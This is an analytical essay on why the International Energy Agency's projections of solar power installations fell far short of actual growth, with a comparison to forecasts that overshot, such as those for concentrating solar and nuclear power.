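# The underestimation of solar power growth as evidence about expert forecasts, including forecasts of AI

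## What the International Energy Agency projected for solar power, and what happened

Solar photovoltaic (PV) panels turn sunlight directly into electricity. For about two decades, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization, projected that yearly installations of these panels would level off or shrink. Yearly installations kept growing, from about 50 gigawatts (GW) in 2015 to 593 GW in 2024. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, though panels reach their rated power only in full sun. The mismatch became a standard example of experts missing an exponential trend, and people who expect rapid progress in artificial intelligence now cite it against more cautious forecasters.

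### The agency and its scenarios

The IEA grew out of the oil crisis of 1973–74. Its main mission has been energy security, and for most of its history that meant fossil fuels. Energy Monitor dates the agency's flagship report, the World Energy Outlook (WEO), to 1977. The IEA has called the WEO "the world's most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections", and policy makers around the world use it.

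The IEA now publishes the WEO every year, projecting the energy system decades ahead under several scenarios. Each scenario is a run of the IEA's model under one set of assumptions, mainly about what governments will do. *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification* (Evans, 2026) describes the three main scenarios in the 2026 edition. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already in law or in force. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into force, and leaves out pledges with no policy behind them. The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 scenario starts from the goal of 1.5°C of warming in 2100 and works backward to what would have to happen to meet it.

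The Stated Policies Scenario matters most for the solar record because it is the central case and the one readers usually take for the IEA's expectation. It replaced the New Policies Scenario in 2019. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the New Policies Scenario as one in which current policies continue and governments renew them when they would otherwise expire. The IEA says that none of these scenarios is a forecast. It publishes forecasts separately in *Renewables*, a yearly report on the renewables market that looks five or six years ahead. Critics of the IEA often fail to distinguish the scenarios from the forecasts.

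### Additions, totals and the shape of growth

Annual additions are the capacity installed in one year, and cumulative capacity is the total installed so far. If additions stay the same every year, the total still rises in a straight line, so an agency can project flat additions and truthfully report that solar will keep growing.

Suppose the world adds 10 GW of solar capacity this year and annual additions grow by 30% a year. This is exponential growth, meaning growth by a constant percentage per period, and at this rate additions double every 2.6 years. After *t* years, annual additions are 10 × 1.3^*t* GW, or about 138 GW after ten years. A forecast that additions would stay at 10 GW a year is then too low by a factor of 14. The error is smaller for the total added over those ten years, which is 100 GW under the flat forecast and about 554 GW under 30% growth, a factor of five and a half.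 A chart of annual additions therefore shows a larger error than a chart of cumulative additions.

Nothing grows exponentially for ever. New technologies tend to follow something closer to an S-curve (also called a sigmoid or logistic curve), which starts out nearly exponential, passes an inflection point where growth per period stops rising and starts to fall, and then flattens toward a ceiling. Put a ceiling of 1,000 GW a year on the same example and additions after *t* years become

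1,000 / (1 + 99 × 1.3^(−*t*)) GW.

After three years, this curve gives 21.7 GW and the pure exponential gives 22.0 GW. The figures are 122 GW and 138 GW after ten years, and about 660 GW and 1,900 GW after twenty. Someone with only the first decade of data would struggle to tell which curve solar power was following, let alone where the ceiling was.

When cumulative solar capacity follows an S-curve, annual additions peak at the curve's inflection point. Projecting flat or falling additions from this year on is therefore a strong claim, because it implies that the whole solar industry is at its inflection point now.

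### Hoekstra's chart

In May 2017, Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, first tweeted the chart that made the record famous, according to Green Car Reports' *Soaring growth of solar power demonstrated in one chart* (2017), and he updated it that November when the IEA released its new Outlook. The vertical axis shows annual additions in gigawatts. A thick black line shows what the world installed, and each coloured line shows what one edition of the WEO projected, starting with 2002. Hoekstra had WEO data for 13 of the previous 16 years, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017). The projections come from the New Policies Scenario, the central one at the time, according to Koomey.

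When an Outlook gives total capacity for only a few widely spaced years, a line of annual additions has to be calculated by subtraction. For example, the Stated Policies Scenario of the 2022 edition puts solar capacity at 3,020 GW in 2030 and 5,573 GW in 2040, an average increase of about 255 GW a year. This method hides variation between the two dates. It also subtracts retired panels, so gross installations would be somewhat higher than the line. Neither effect can explain the flat lines of the early editions, because a rising trend would still appear as higher averages in later periods, and few panels were then old enough to retire.

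The black line on the chart, which shows actual installations, climbs steeply, while the coloured lines branching off it, which show the IEA's projections, are nearly level or declining. Koomey observes that the IEA raised its starting point every year to match the latest installations but did not change the trend it projected after the first year. Hoekstra wrote that every edition since 2002 had "assumed the sector would hardly grow or even contract".

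In early 2016 the IEA projected that the world would add 50 GW of solar a year, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024). In 2017 the world added 98.9 GW, according to an estimate by the industry association SolarPower Europe cited in DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018). The WEO of late 2016 had a special focus on renewables but still projected that growth would level out at once and then decline, even with governments' pledges under the Paris climate agreement included, as Mother Jones' *In 2002, the IEA Predicted Solar Was Going Nowhere* (2017) pointed out. Two years later the New Policies Scenario projected that additions would fall steadily to 90 GW a year by 2035, a projection that pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* set beside an updated version of Hoekstra's chart. Three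 researchers at LUT University in Finland report in pv magazine that by 2024 the world was adding 593 GW a year.

In *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, the IEA argued that the combined policy ambitions of the US, the EU, Japan, China and India would require only about 70 GW of solar a year. Under its much greener Sustainable Development Scenario, these regions would reach about 120 GW a year to 2030. In 2023, China alone installed at least 235 GW, according to REN21's *Renewables 2024*.

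The largest reported miss is in the oldest editions. According to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?*, the Outlooks of 2002 to 2010 projected additions of 1 to 5 GW for 2015, but 50 GW was installed. Unearthed is the news outlet of Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewables, and the article gives the range without the tables behind it. The 50 GW fits the IEA's own numbers, since its early-2016 projection started from about that level. The range of 1 to 5 GW is safer to treat as an order of magnitude than as exact figures. Even if the 2010 edition actually implied 10 GW for 2015, twice the top of that range, the IEA would have missed by a factor of five over five years.

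| Projection | Additions projected | Additions installed |
|---|---|---|
| WEO 2002–2010 (Unearthed) | 1–5 GW in 2015 | about 50 GW in 2015 |
| Early 2016 (Business Insider) | 50 GW a year | 98.9 GW in 2017 |
| WEO 2018, New Policies Scenario (pv magazine) | steady decline to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 593 GW in 2024 |
| WEO 2022, Stated Policies Scenario | about 255 GW a year, average for 2030–2040 | 593 GW in 2024 |

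The 2018 edition's figure for 2035 could in principle still prove right, but its path to that figure is already wrong. A steady decline from just under 100 GW to 90 GW would put 2024 somewhere in the nineties, and the world installed six times that. The comparison with the 2022 edition is looser, and part of the gap comes from a difference in units. The IEA's scenario totals count the power that plants can deliver to the grid as alternating current, while many installation counts add up the panels' direct-current ratings, which are higher, often by a fifth or more. This difference is relevant to a twofold gap but hardly affects a tenfold one.

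pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) saw a turn in the 2019 edition, in which wind and solar supplied more than half of the growth in electricity generation to 2040. The criticism did not stop there. As late as November 2026 Hannam (2026), in *"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth*, presented a chart of the underestimates from a new book on the subject.

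### The LUT study

A chart of one technology doesn't show whether the IEA's modellers were poor at projecting in general. A team at LUT University compared the projections in every World Energy Outlook published from 1993 to 2022 with later data. The study covered both business-as-usual scenarios and normative ones, which aim for greater sustainability. It appeared in 2025 in *Renewable and Sustainable Energy Reviews*, and Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer summarised it in pv magazine.

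The IEA's projections of total demand for primary energy (energy in its raw form, such as coal or crude oil) and final energy (energy as users buy it) were largely accurate. But its projections of renewable power were far too low across the editions, and it underestimated solar the most.

World energy demand usually changes by a few per cent a year, so a modeller who extends the recent trend will be roughly right. For most of the period, solar was also too small to affect the total much. An agency can therefore forecast demand well for thirty years while missing solar by a factor of ten, so a good record on demand gives little reason to trust its forecasts for a small technology that doubles every two or three years.

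The agency underestimated solar growth even in scenarios that start from a climate target. In the 2022 edition's Net Zero scenario, the highest for solar in all the editions LUT examined, annual additions peak at 657 GW in 2040 and are lower by 2050. Actual additions came within about a tenth of that peak in 2024, sixteen years earlier than in the scenario and without a net-zero programme on anything like the scale it assumes.

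LUT is not a neutral referee, though. Its researchers build energy models of their own, and one of these has 63.4 terawatts (TW, thousands of gigawatts) of solar worldwide, where the IEA's highest figure is 15.5 TW in 2050. LUT's scenarios have missed too, on the other side. Its 2017 pathway to fully renewable electricity had 3,513 GW of solar in place by 2025, and the actual total was nearer 2,800 GW. (LUT could answer that a pathway to a goal is not a forecast, which is also the IEA's answer.)

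Earlier reviews had found the same pattern. The Energy Watch Group and Lappeenranta University of Technology (now LUT) called the IEA's solar and wind projections from 1994 to 2014 "misleading", according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. Teske's *IEA World Energy Outlook: A critical review 2000-2020* found the projections too low for renewables and too high for fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture. Two of the three reviews come from the same university, so they count as fewer than three independent confirmations. This hardly matters for the direction of the error, because checking it only requires comparing the published projections with installed capacity.

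### Installations year by year

The yearly counts come from several sources, which do not all use the same method. The 2018 figure is from the IEA's *Renewable capacity growth worldwide stalled in 2018*. pv magazine's *Record solar numbers expected this year but IEA highlights pricing concern* (2021) gives the agency's estimate for 2021, and TaiyangNews' *IEA: Solar PV To Drive 80% Of Renewables Growth By 2030* gives its estimate for 2025. REN21 puts China's share of the 2023 additions at 58%, so China's 235 GW implies a world total of about 405 GW. The 2026 figure is a forecast by the analysis firm GlobalData, reported in Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026).

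| Year | Solar PV added worldwide |
|---|---|
| 2015 | about 50 GW |
| 2017 | 98.9 GW |
| 2018 | 97 GW |
| 2021 | almost 160 GW (estimate made that December) |
| 2023 | about 405 GW |
| 2024 | 593 GW |
| 2025 | about 600 GW (estimate made that October) |
| 2026 | below 2025 (forecast) |

Cumulative solar capacity rose from 402 GW at the end of 2017 to 1,185 GW at the end of 2022, an average increase of about 157 GW a year.

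From 2015 to 2024 additions grew by about 32% a year, close to the 30% in the textbook example above, but the growth was uneven. It stopped in 2018, when additions fell short of the 100 GW that many had expected, while additions in 2024 were about 46% higher than in 2023. In 2025 additions barely rose. GlobalData expects them to fall in 2026 for the first time since 2018, because of policy shifts in China, the US and Pakistan, and to recover from 2027.

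The installation counts may also be wrong. The 16 November issue of the IEA's newsletter *Energy Snapshot* (2026) was about "missing" solar panels and what they mean for the growth of renewables. Panels can be missing from the statistics when factories have shipped them but nobody has recorded their installation. The installation figures are still correct if these panels are in warehouses. But if they have been installed, actual additions have been higher than the table shows, the old projections were further off than they look, and some of the plateau since 2024 could be due to undercounting. Official counts could easily lag in fast-growing markets such as Pakistan, whose "Solar Blitz" Lopez and colleagues describe in pv magazine.

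### The IEA's revisions since 2018

The IEA describes its *Renewables* reports as forecasts, so they are a fairer test than its scenarios. In October 2018 it expected 575 GW of new solar from 2018 through 2023, about 96 GW a year, and pv magazine's *IEA low-balls solar growth (again)* (2018) objected that the agency was again forecasting flat growth. Additions in 2018, 2021 and 2023 alone came to more than 650 GW, exceeding the forecast for all six years, although its caution had looked sensible for a single year.

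The IEA then began raising its forecasts. In May 2021 it increased its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% from six months earlier, according to *'Exceptional new normal'* (Evans, 2021). The world had installed about 280 GW of renewable capacity in 2020, 45% more than in 2019. In *Renewables 2024*, the IEA forecast 5,500 GW of new renewable capacity by 2030, 80% of it solar, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV to account for 80% of the world's renewable capacity additions*. That is about 4,400 GW of solar.

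In October 2025, the IEA's *Renewables’ global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* lowered the forecast for new renewables by 2030 from 5,500 GW to 4,600 GW. Most of this drop came from shortening the forecast period by a year, which removed one very large year of installations from the total. When the same years are compared, the cut was 248 GW according to TaiyangNews, which agrees with the 5% in pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). Slower expected growth in the US and China brought the forecast down, despite faster growth in India, Europe and the emerging economies. The IEA still expected annual solar additions to rise from about 600 GW in 2025 to 700 GW by 2030.

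The IEA's *Renewables 2026*, published in early November 2026, forecasts 3.6 TW of new solar between 2026 and 2031, according to *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). Over six years that averages 600 GW a year, almost exactly what the world added in 2024 and again in 2025. The Outlooks project similar annual additions. The 2025 edition has them averaging between 540 and 650 GW a year to 2035, depending on the scenario, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Evans writes that the main scenarios changed little in the 2026 edition, despite the energy shock from the Hormuz crisis.

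The IEA is again projecting that solar additions will stay, on average, near their current level. This time installations have been flat for a year and are probably falling, which was not true when the IEA made most of its earlier flat projections. The same was true in 2018, and additions then rose sixfold in six years. If 30% growth resumed from a base of 600 GW in 2026, the six years to 2031 would bring about 7.7 TW of new solar, more than twice the IEA's forecast. Lopez and colleagues expect the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030, while the IEA's October 2025 forecast for 2030 was 700 GW.

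## Why the projections fell short

The IEA says its solar projections were low because its scenarios were never forecasts. It told DW this in 2018, and the 2024 Outlook repeats it, according to Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*. Critics respond that the IEA assumed solar would stay expensive, or that experts and their institutions are slow to believe in rapid change. All of these explanations could be partly true, and the record provides some evidence of how much each one matters.

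### The defence that scenarios are not forecasts

Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, defended the projections in November 2015, in an answer quoted by pv magazine. He said the IEA looks at how much support governments are giving solar when it makes its projections, and raises them if governments give more the next year. He added that solar was only 0.1% of the world's energy mix, and that the solar numbers in the IEA's climate-driven scenario, which assumes strong support, were "on the dot".

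A change of policy doesn't refute a projection that assumed fixed policies, but policy changes don't fully explain why the IEA's projections were too low. The LUT study found that the IEA's scenarios that assume strong climate policy were also too low. The IEA's short-term market reports, which are forecasts and cover periods too short for policy to change much, did little better.

The IEA's renewable forecasts from 2013 to 2016 consistently showed annual additions dropping in the first forecast year and then holding steady, although additions had risen every year for a decade (Evans, 2016, *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?*). In 2015 the world added a record 153 GW of renewable capacity of all kinds. The 2016 edition forecast 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018. By DW's figures, solar and wind alone came to 151.5 GW in 2017, when the forecast was barely a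 year old. The same edition put total additions through 2021 at 825 GW, and more than half that amount was added in 2019 and 2020 alone.

The IEA knew its forecasts might be wrong. From 2015 it published an "accelerated case" beside its main forecast. The 2016 accelerated case had 1,061 GW by 2021, 29% more than the main forecast, and depended on better grid integration, stable policy and cheaper finance. Paolo Frankl, then head of the agency's renewables division, told journalists that flat growth wasn't the only possibility. In May 2021 the IEA's main forecast exceeded the accelerated case it had published six months earlier.

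Policy sometimes surprised the agency. In 2017, it attributed a more optimistic solar forecast partly to policy changes in China. But Evans reported that the biggest revision in May 2021 was also for China, where more projects than expected were going ahead without subsidies. This fits Hoekstra's objection, made to pv magazine USA, that policy could explain the gap only if governments had added a lot of unplanned subsidies every year, which they didn't always do.

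Koomey compared the Outlook's three scenarios to see how much policy affected its projections. In the 2017 edition, annual solar installations in 2040 were almost twice as high in the New Policies Scenario as in the Current Policies Scenario, which lets policies expire. In the 2018 edition, the difference was about 50%. The stronger policies of the Sustainable Development Scenario roughly doubled installations again in both editions. Koomey concluded that the IEA treated policy as the main driver of renewables, and perhaps the only one. Even on that assumption, the flat line is odd, because policies had produced fast growth for a decade and keeping them should have produced more, yet growth stopped at once in the projections.

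### Costs and the experience curve

Koomey's other objection was about cost. For many mass-produced goods, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This regularity is the experience curve, or Wright's law, after a 1936 study of airplanes. If *x* is cumulative production and *C*(*x*) is unit cost, then

*C*(*x*) = *C*(*x*₀) × (*x* / *x*₀)^(−*b*),

and each doubling leaves a fraction 2^(−*b*) of the cost. With *b* = 0.32 this fraction is 80%, so cost falls by 20% per doubling. Two doublings leave 64% of the original cost, and five leave 33%.

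A modeller who expects two doublings will therefore expect solar to cost about twice as much as a modeller who expects five does. If the model then selects power plants by cost, the high cost holds deployment down and low deployment keeps the cost high, so a projection can be internally consistent even when it is far too low.

The New Policies Scenario doesn't seem to have been even this consistent. The world had about 400 GW of solar at the end of 2017. Adding 100 GW a year for twenty more years would bring the total to 2,400 GW, a little over two and a half doublings. If each doubling cut the cost by 20–25%, the range Koomey gives for solar, the cost would fall by about half. Koomey asks why annual installations wouldn't then rise. One possible reason is that the IEA's model arbitrarily limited the share of wind and solar in the grid. Koomey and colleagues had earlier found that such limits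 held wind back in a US government model, even under high carbon taxes. That the IEA's model had one is still a guess, and Hoekstra complained that outsiders can't see how the model works.

The agency's cost figures were also too high. The Energy Watch Group objected that solar investment costs in 2015 were already at the level the IEA assumed for 2025 to 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast inadequately low, includes serious errors, says NGO* (2015). A year later Breyer, of the LUT team, told Evans that the IEA's capital cost figures were 20–30% too high. Tim Buckley of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis expected solar system costs to fall by 5–10% a year, while the IEA assumed 4%.

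If costs are falling by 15% a year, cost figures that are one or two years old will be 20–30% too high. On its own, this error should delay growth in a model by a year or two. It can't flatten growth entirely, so the flat line must come mostly from something else, such as the slow cost decline that the IEA assumed for later years, a limit inside the model, or the treatment of policy.

Climate modellers also underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) draws on integrated assessment models, which combine the energy system, the economy and the climate. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams with what happened. On average, the projections had the investment cost of solar systems falling by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020,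 and none reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over the decade, the cost fell by about 80%, compared with 23% in the average projection.

Many of these models do include the experience curve. But if a model's investment choices take future cost declines into account, it may project solar being built faster than is physically possible. To prevent this, modellers cap the speed of deployment and set a minimum cost. They have little evidence for where to set either limit, and both make solar more expensive and less widespread in the results. Way and colleagues show that real costs have repeatedly fallen below these minimums.

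Old data may explain most of the remaining gap. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) compared about 570 scenarios from 13 integrated assessment models with their own forecasts of solar costs in 2040. Solar cost more than the researchers' median forecast in 85% of the scenarios. Many scenarios had overstated solar's starting cost, and once Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected for this, most were in line with the median. For wind, only 38% of the scenarios were above the median, so these models don't seem to be biased against renewables in general.

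The IEA also had to correct its assumptions about the cost of financing. A solar plant needs no fuel, and nearly all its costs come before it produces anything, so the price of its electricity depends heavily on how much it costs to raise money. In its 2020 Outlook, the IEA made a major update to these assumptions for wind and solar, which raised its projections significantly, according to Evans.

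To see why this matters, take a plant that costs $985 per kilowatt to build and yields 1.2 megawatt-hours per kilowatt a year, which are the averages across countries for 2022 in Baumgärtner and Farmer's data. Suppose that the owner repays the construction cost over 25 years and spends 1% of it each year on upkeep. At 8% interest the electricity costs about $85 per megawatt-hour, and at 4% about $61, with exactly the same panels. The 2020 revision is awkward for the IEA's defence, because it changed the agency's view of financial conditions and didn't depend on any new solar policy. (Policy and finance are not fully separate, though, since investors accept lower returns when governments guarantee a plant's income.)

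### How well simple trends would have done

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well forecasters could have predicted the costs of 53 technologies by extrapolating past trends, without the benefit of hindsight. From every past date the data allowed, they estimated the cost trend over the preceding five years and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the forecast period about as expected from their formula, so a forecaster using the method would have known roughly how far to trust it. Beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, although there are few data for those periods. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran a similar test on 51 technologies with the experience curve, which did only slightly better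 than the plain time trend.

Both samples consist of technologies that did improve, so a forecaster can't use the tests to identify which new technologies will. Lafond and colleagues also assume that future production is known, which is what the IEA got wrong for solar. The experience curve predicts what panels will cost after five doublings, but not when or whether those doublings will happen.

A plain time trend avoids this problem. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) used solar costs from 1977 to 2009 to project that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. In 2020, auctions in India and China awarded solar contracts at an average of 4.7 cents, by Evans's figures. This is only a rough check, because auctions are for large plants, which are cheaper than home systems. Way and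 colleagues add that an experience-curve forecast of 2020 solar costs, published in 2010, was far more accurate than any projection from the IEA or the integrated assessment models.

Instead of extending a trend, forecasters can ask specialists for a range of future costs, a method known as expert elicitation. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods for six energy technologies, checking forecasts up to ten years old against actual costs in 2019. The trend models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods overestimated costs in five of the six cases, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. Meng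 and colleagues warn against using results from six related technologies over one decade to rank the methods in general.

A forecaster using past data would have come much closer than the IEA did, but would probably still have fallen short. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* (Nijsse, Mercure and colleagues, 2023) reports that solar capacity grew by 25% a year between 2010 and 2020 and that costs fell by 15% a year, with a learning rate of around 20% per doubling of capacity. These numbers are not quite consistent, because at that learning rate, growth of 25% a year should lower costs by only 7% a year, and even growth of 40% would lower them by only 10%. The difference is probably due in part to unusually high prices at the start of the decade. Nagy and colleagues noted that expensive materials had pushed solar costs up in the years before their forecast, and that the industry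 expected the increase to be temporary.

### Growth bias and cautious experts

Most people are bad at judging exponential growth by eye. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold each year, so the answer is about 22,000. In experiments like this one, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the subjects to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them didn't help.

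*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, 2009) reported a related error outside the laboratory. A US survey asked households how much they would expect to repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over twelve monthly instalments, and what interest rate this implied. Someone who repays $1,200 is paying about 35% a year, not the tempting answer of 20%, because the debt shrinks every month. Nearly all respondents underestimated the rate, and those who underestimated it most tended to borrow more and save less.

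These results don't show that the IEA's modellers made the same mistake. The subjects were guessing from a few numbers, while the modellers ran a large simulation. People with this bias also underestimate growth but still expect some, whereas the IEA projected almost none. The bias could affect modellers when they pick a cap on deployment or decide that a result looks too high to be plausible, but neither study tested this.

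Hoekstra has a different psychological explanation. According to Green Car Reports, he doubted that the established energy industry had manipulated the projections, and said he had found in his work on other radical innovations that "experts are simply very conservative in their own field". *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (Hoekstra and Alkemade, 2025), a later paper on electric trucks, reanalysed a database of 1,100 expert forecasts. Their trend put battery packs at about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but market prices reached that level in 2024. More recent forecasts were lower, so the experts were following the fall in prices rather than anticipating it, much as the IEA kept raising its starting point for solar.

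Batteries, however, are another technology that improved quickly, and experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the US were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, and those forecasters were presumably working in their own field too.

Some critics suspect that political bias skewed the projections. Claudia Kemfert of the German Institute for Economic Research told DW that the fossil fuel and nuclear industries have an interest in exaggerating the cost of renewables. Sven Teske, who later wrote a critical review of the Outlooks, said he had heard unofficially that the amount of nuclear power in IEA scenarios was "basically dictated". His claim is hearsay, and it isn't about solar. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* points out that political bias can't explain why Greenpeace's projections were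 also too low. Jenny Chase, a solar analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, has also noted that other forecasters were wrong too.

The projections did not all fall short in the same way. In 2015, BloombergNEF (then Bloomberg New Energy Finance) and Greenpeace both projected that annual solar additions would keep growing, while the IEA projected that they would stay flat, according to pv magazine. Underestimating solar was common, and old cost data or general caution could explain that. The flat projection is harder to attribute to forecasters in general, and suggests a problem with how the IEA built its scenarios.

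### Policy shocks and the underlying trend

Government decisions changed the course of solar power. Feed-in tariffs, which guarantee producers a fixed price for their electricity, drew large investments into solar, mainly in Germany. Nijsse and colleagues credit these tariffs, followed by Chinese involvement in the supply chain, with bringing solar to mainstream markets. Someone extrapolating solar costs in the 1990s could not have known that either would happen.

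But the cost trend is older than both. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that solar electricity became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1957 and 2005, before Chinese panels entered world markets in 2007, and about ten times cheaper after that. They attribute roughly half of the later reduction to China, which they calculate is only 0.05% of the total decline. That percentage is based on the decline in dollars, nearly all of which happened while solar was still a niche product for satellites and remote places. In proportional terms, the latest tenfold reduction is one of four, and it is the one that made solar competitive with fossil fuels, so China's part in it matters far more to the installation record than 0.05% suggests.

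Solar production had also been growing for a long time, by about 37% a year on average, with large swings, over the 41 years of data that Lafond and colleagues use. A single year without growth would have been about one and a half standard deviations below the average, which is not unusual. Ten such years in a row would have been about five standard deviations below it, assuming that growth is independent from year to year and the underlying trend holds.

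The trend held partly because governments kept adding support. Nobody could have listed the new programmes in advance, but it was reasonable to expect some, and a scenario that leaves them all out will repeatedly underestimate growth. Such a scenario still isn't a lower limit, because governments also withdraw support. GlobalData's forecast that installations will fall in 2026 is based on policy shifts of that kind.

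## Forecasts that overshot

Some forecasters who took solar's exponential growth seriously overestimated it by as much as the IEA underestimated it. Forecasts for other energy technologies have been too high by a factor of ten or more.

### Solar extrapolations and price targets

In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated solar's output as well as its cost. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013 and supplied about 0.22% of the world's energy, while total energy consumption grew by 2.6% a year. If both trends continued, solar's share would reach 20% after *t* years, where

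0.0022 × 1.425^*t* = 0.2 × 1.026^*t*.

The solution was 13.7 years, which gave a date of 2027. Farmer and Lafond warned that this was only an extrapolation and that production seemed likely to deviate from exponential growth.

Solar generated 2,778 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, about 8.7% of the world's electricity, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). That is 10 exajoules (EJ). *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports a world energy supply of just over 600 EJ, so solar's share of all energy was under 2%. However, the statistics behind the extrapolation used to count solar power as the fossil fuel needed to generate the same electricity, so a fair comparison has to use that method. If power stations turn about 38% of their fuel's energy into electricity, solar's share on the old method is roughly 4%. The extrapolation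 implies 11% for 2025, so after twelve years it was nearly three times too high.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, went much further. According to Live Science's *Solar Power to Rule in 20 Years, Futurists Say*, he said in 2008 that solar was doubling every two years, which means a thousandfold increase in 20 years, and that it would then meet all of the world's energy needs. In the version in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil uses math to prove that we have no energy*, he started from half a percent of world energy, which eight doublings would raise to more than 100%, and allowed a couple more doublings for growing demand. In 2016 he started from 2% and expected 100% in 12 years. Morris (2016) pointed out in *Ray Kurzweil* that six doublings from 2% give 128%.

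The 2016 forecast got both solar's starting share and its doubling time wrong. Solar generated 256 TWh in 2015, according to Ember, which is less than half a percent of world energy even on the old counting method. Its output has since doubled about every three years instead of every two, so it would grow 16-fold over 12 years instead of 64-fold. Correcting both numbers lowers the forecast for 2028 from 128% of world energy to 6 or 7%.

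The US government was too optimistic about prices. In 1975 it hired the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA research centre, to develop solar modules (finished panels) that could sell for $0.50 per watt by 1985, or $1.07 in 1985 dollars. The price fell from $75 to $5 in the same dollars, according to the project's final report, *Electricity from Photovoltaic Solar Cells* (Callaghan and McDonald, 1986). Other buyers may have paid more, since *Photovoltaic Industry Progress Through 1984* (Watts, Smith and Dirks, 1985) put commercial prices at about $7. To meet the target, the price had to fall by 35% a year for ten years. The price fell by about 24% a year, much faster than solar's long-run average of 10%, but ended at nearly five times the target.

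Manufacturers eventually beat the price target. Farmer and Lafond put the cost of modules in 2013 at $0.82 per watt, which is below the target even before adjusting for nearly three decades of inflation. The federal programme missed its production target by more. It aimed for 10 to 20 GW a year by 2000, when the whole world made about 0.3 GW. Its managers could defend this overestimate the way the IEA defends its underestimates, because a target isn't a forecast and the government cut back its support in the early 1980s.

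### Concentrating solar, nuclear, hydrogen and cultured meat

The IEA was also too optimistic about concentrating solar power, in which mirrors focus sunlight to heat a fluid and the heat drives a turbine. In 2010 it published roadmaps for this technology and for PV on the same day. It expected concentrating solar to become competitive in the sunniest countries by 2020, at least for uses other than round-the-clock supply, according to the summary in Evwind's *Concentrating Solar Power*. Under the PV roadmap, PV would supply 5% of the world's electricity by 2030, according to Scientific American.

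| | Solar PV | Concentrating solar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of electricity in 2050, 2010 roadmap | 11% | 11.3% |
| Share of electricity in 2050, 2014 roadmap | 16% | 11% |
| Capacity installed | about 2,400 GW (2025) | 7.2 GW (2024) |
| Average cost of electricity in 2025 | $44 per MWh | $115 per MWh |

The 2014 shares are from Deign, in *IEA's roadmap for 11% CSP*. The PV capacity is a count by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), reported in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026). Some other counts are higher. The concentrating solar capacity is from REN21's *Renewables 2025 Global Status Report* (2025), and the costs are from *Renewable power generation costs 2025*.

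In its 2010 roadmaps, the IEA gave PV and concentrating solar almost the same share of electricity in 2050. The world now has more than 300 times as much PV as concentrating solar. PV passed its 2030 milestone in 2023, while concentrating solar supplies less than 0.1% of the world's electricity. Both roadmaps assumed supportive policy, so neither was a plain forecast, but they erred in opposite directions under the same assumption, which counts against the idea that the IEA was simply biased against renewables.

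The IEA's *Technology Roadmap Solar Thermal Electricity* (2014) reported that growth in concentrating solar had been "less than expected" since 2010, yet kept the share for 2050 at 11%. Developers' plans also overshot. According to IRENA's *Concentrating Solar Power*, the world had about 2 GW in 2012, and developers planned another 12 GW by 2015. In 2024 the total was only about half of the roughly 14 GW those plans implied.

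Nuclear power fell short of forecasts by even more gigawatts. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have more than 3,500 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. The actual figure was about 350 GW, so the forecast was at least ten times too high.

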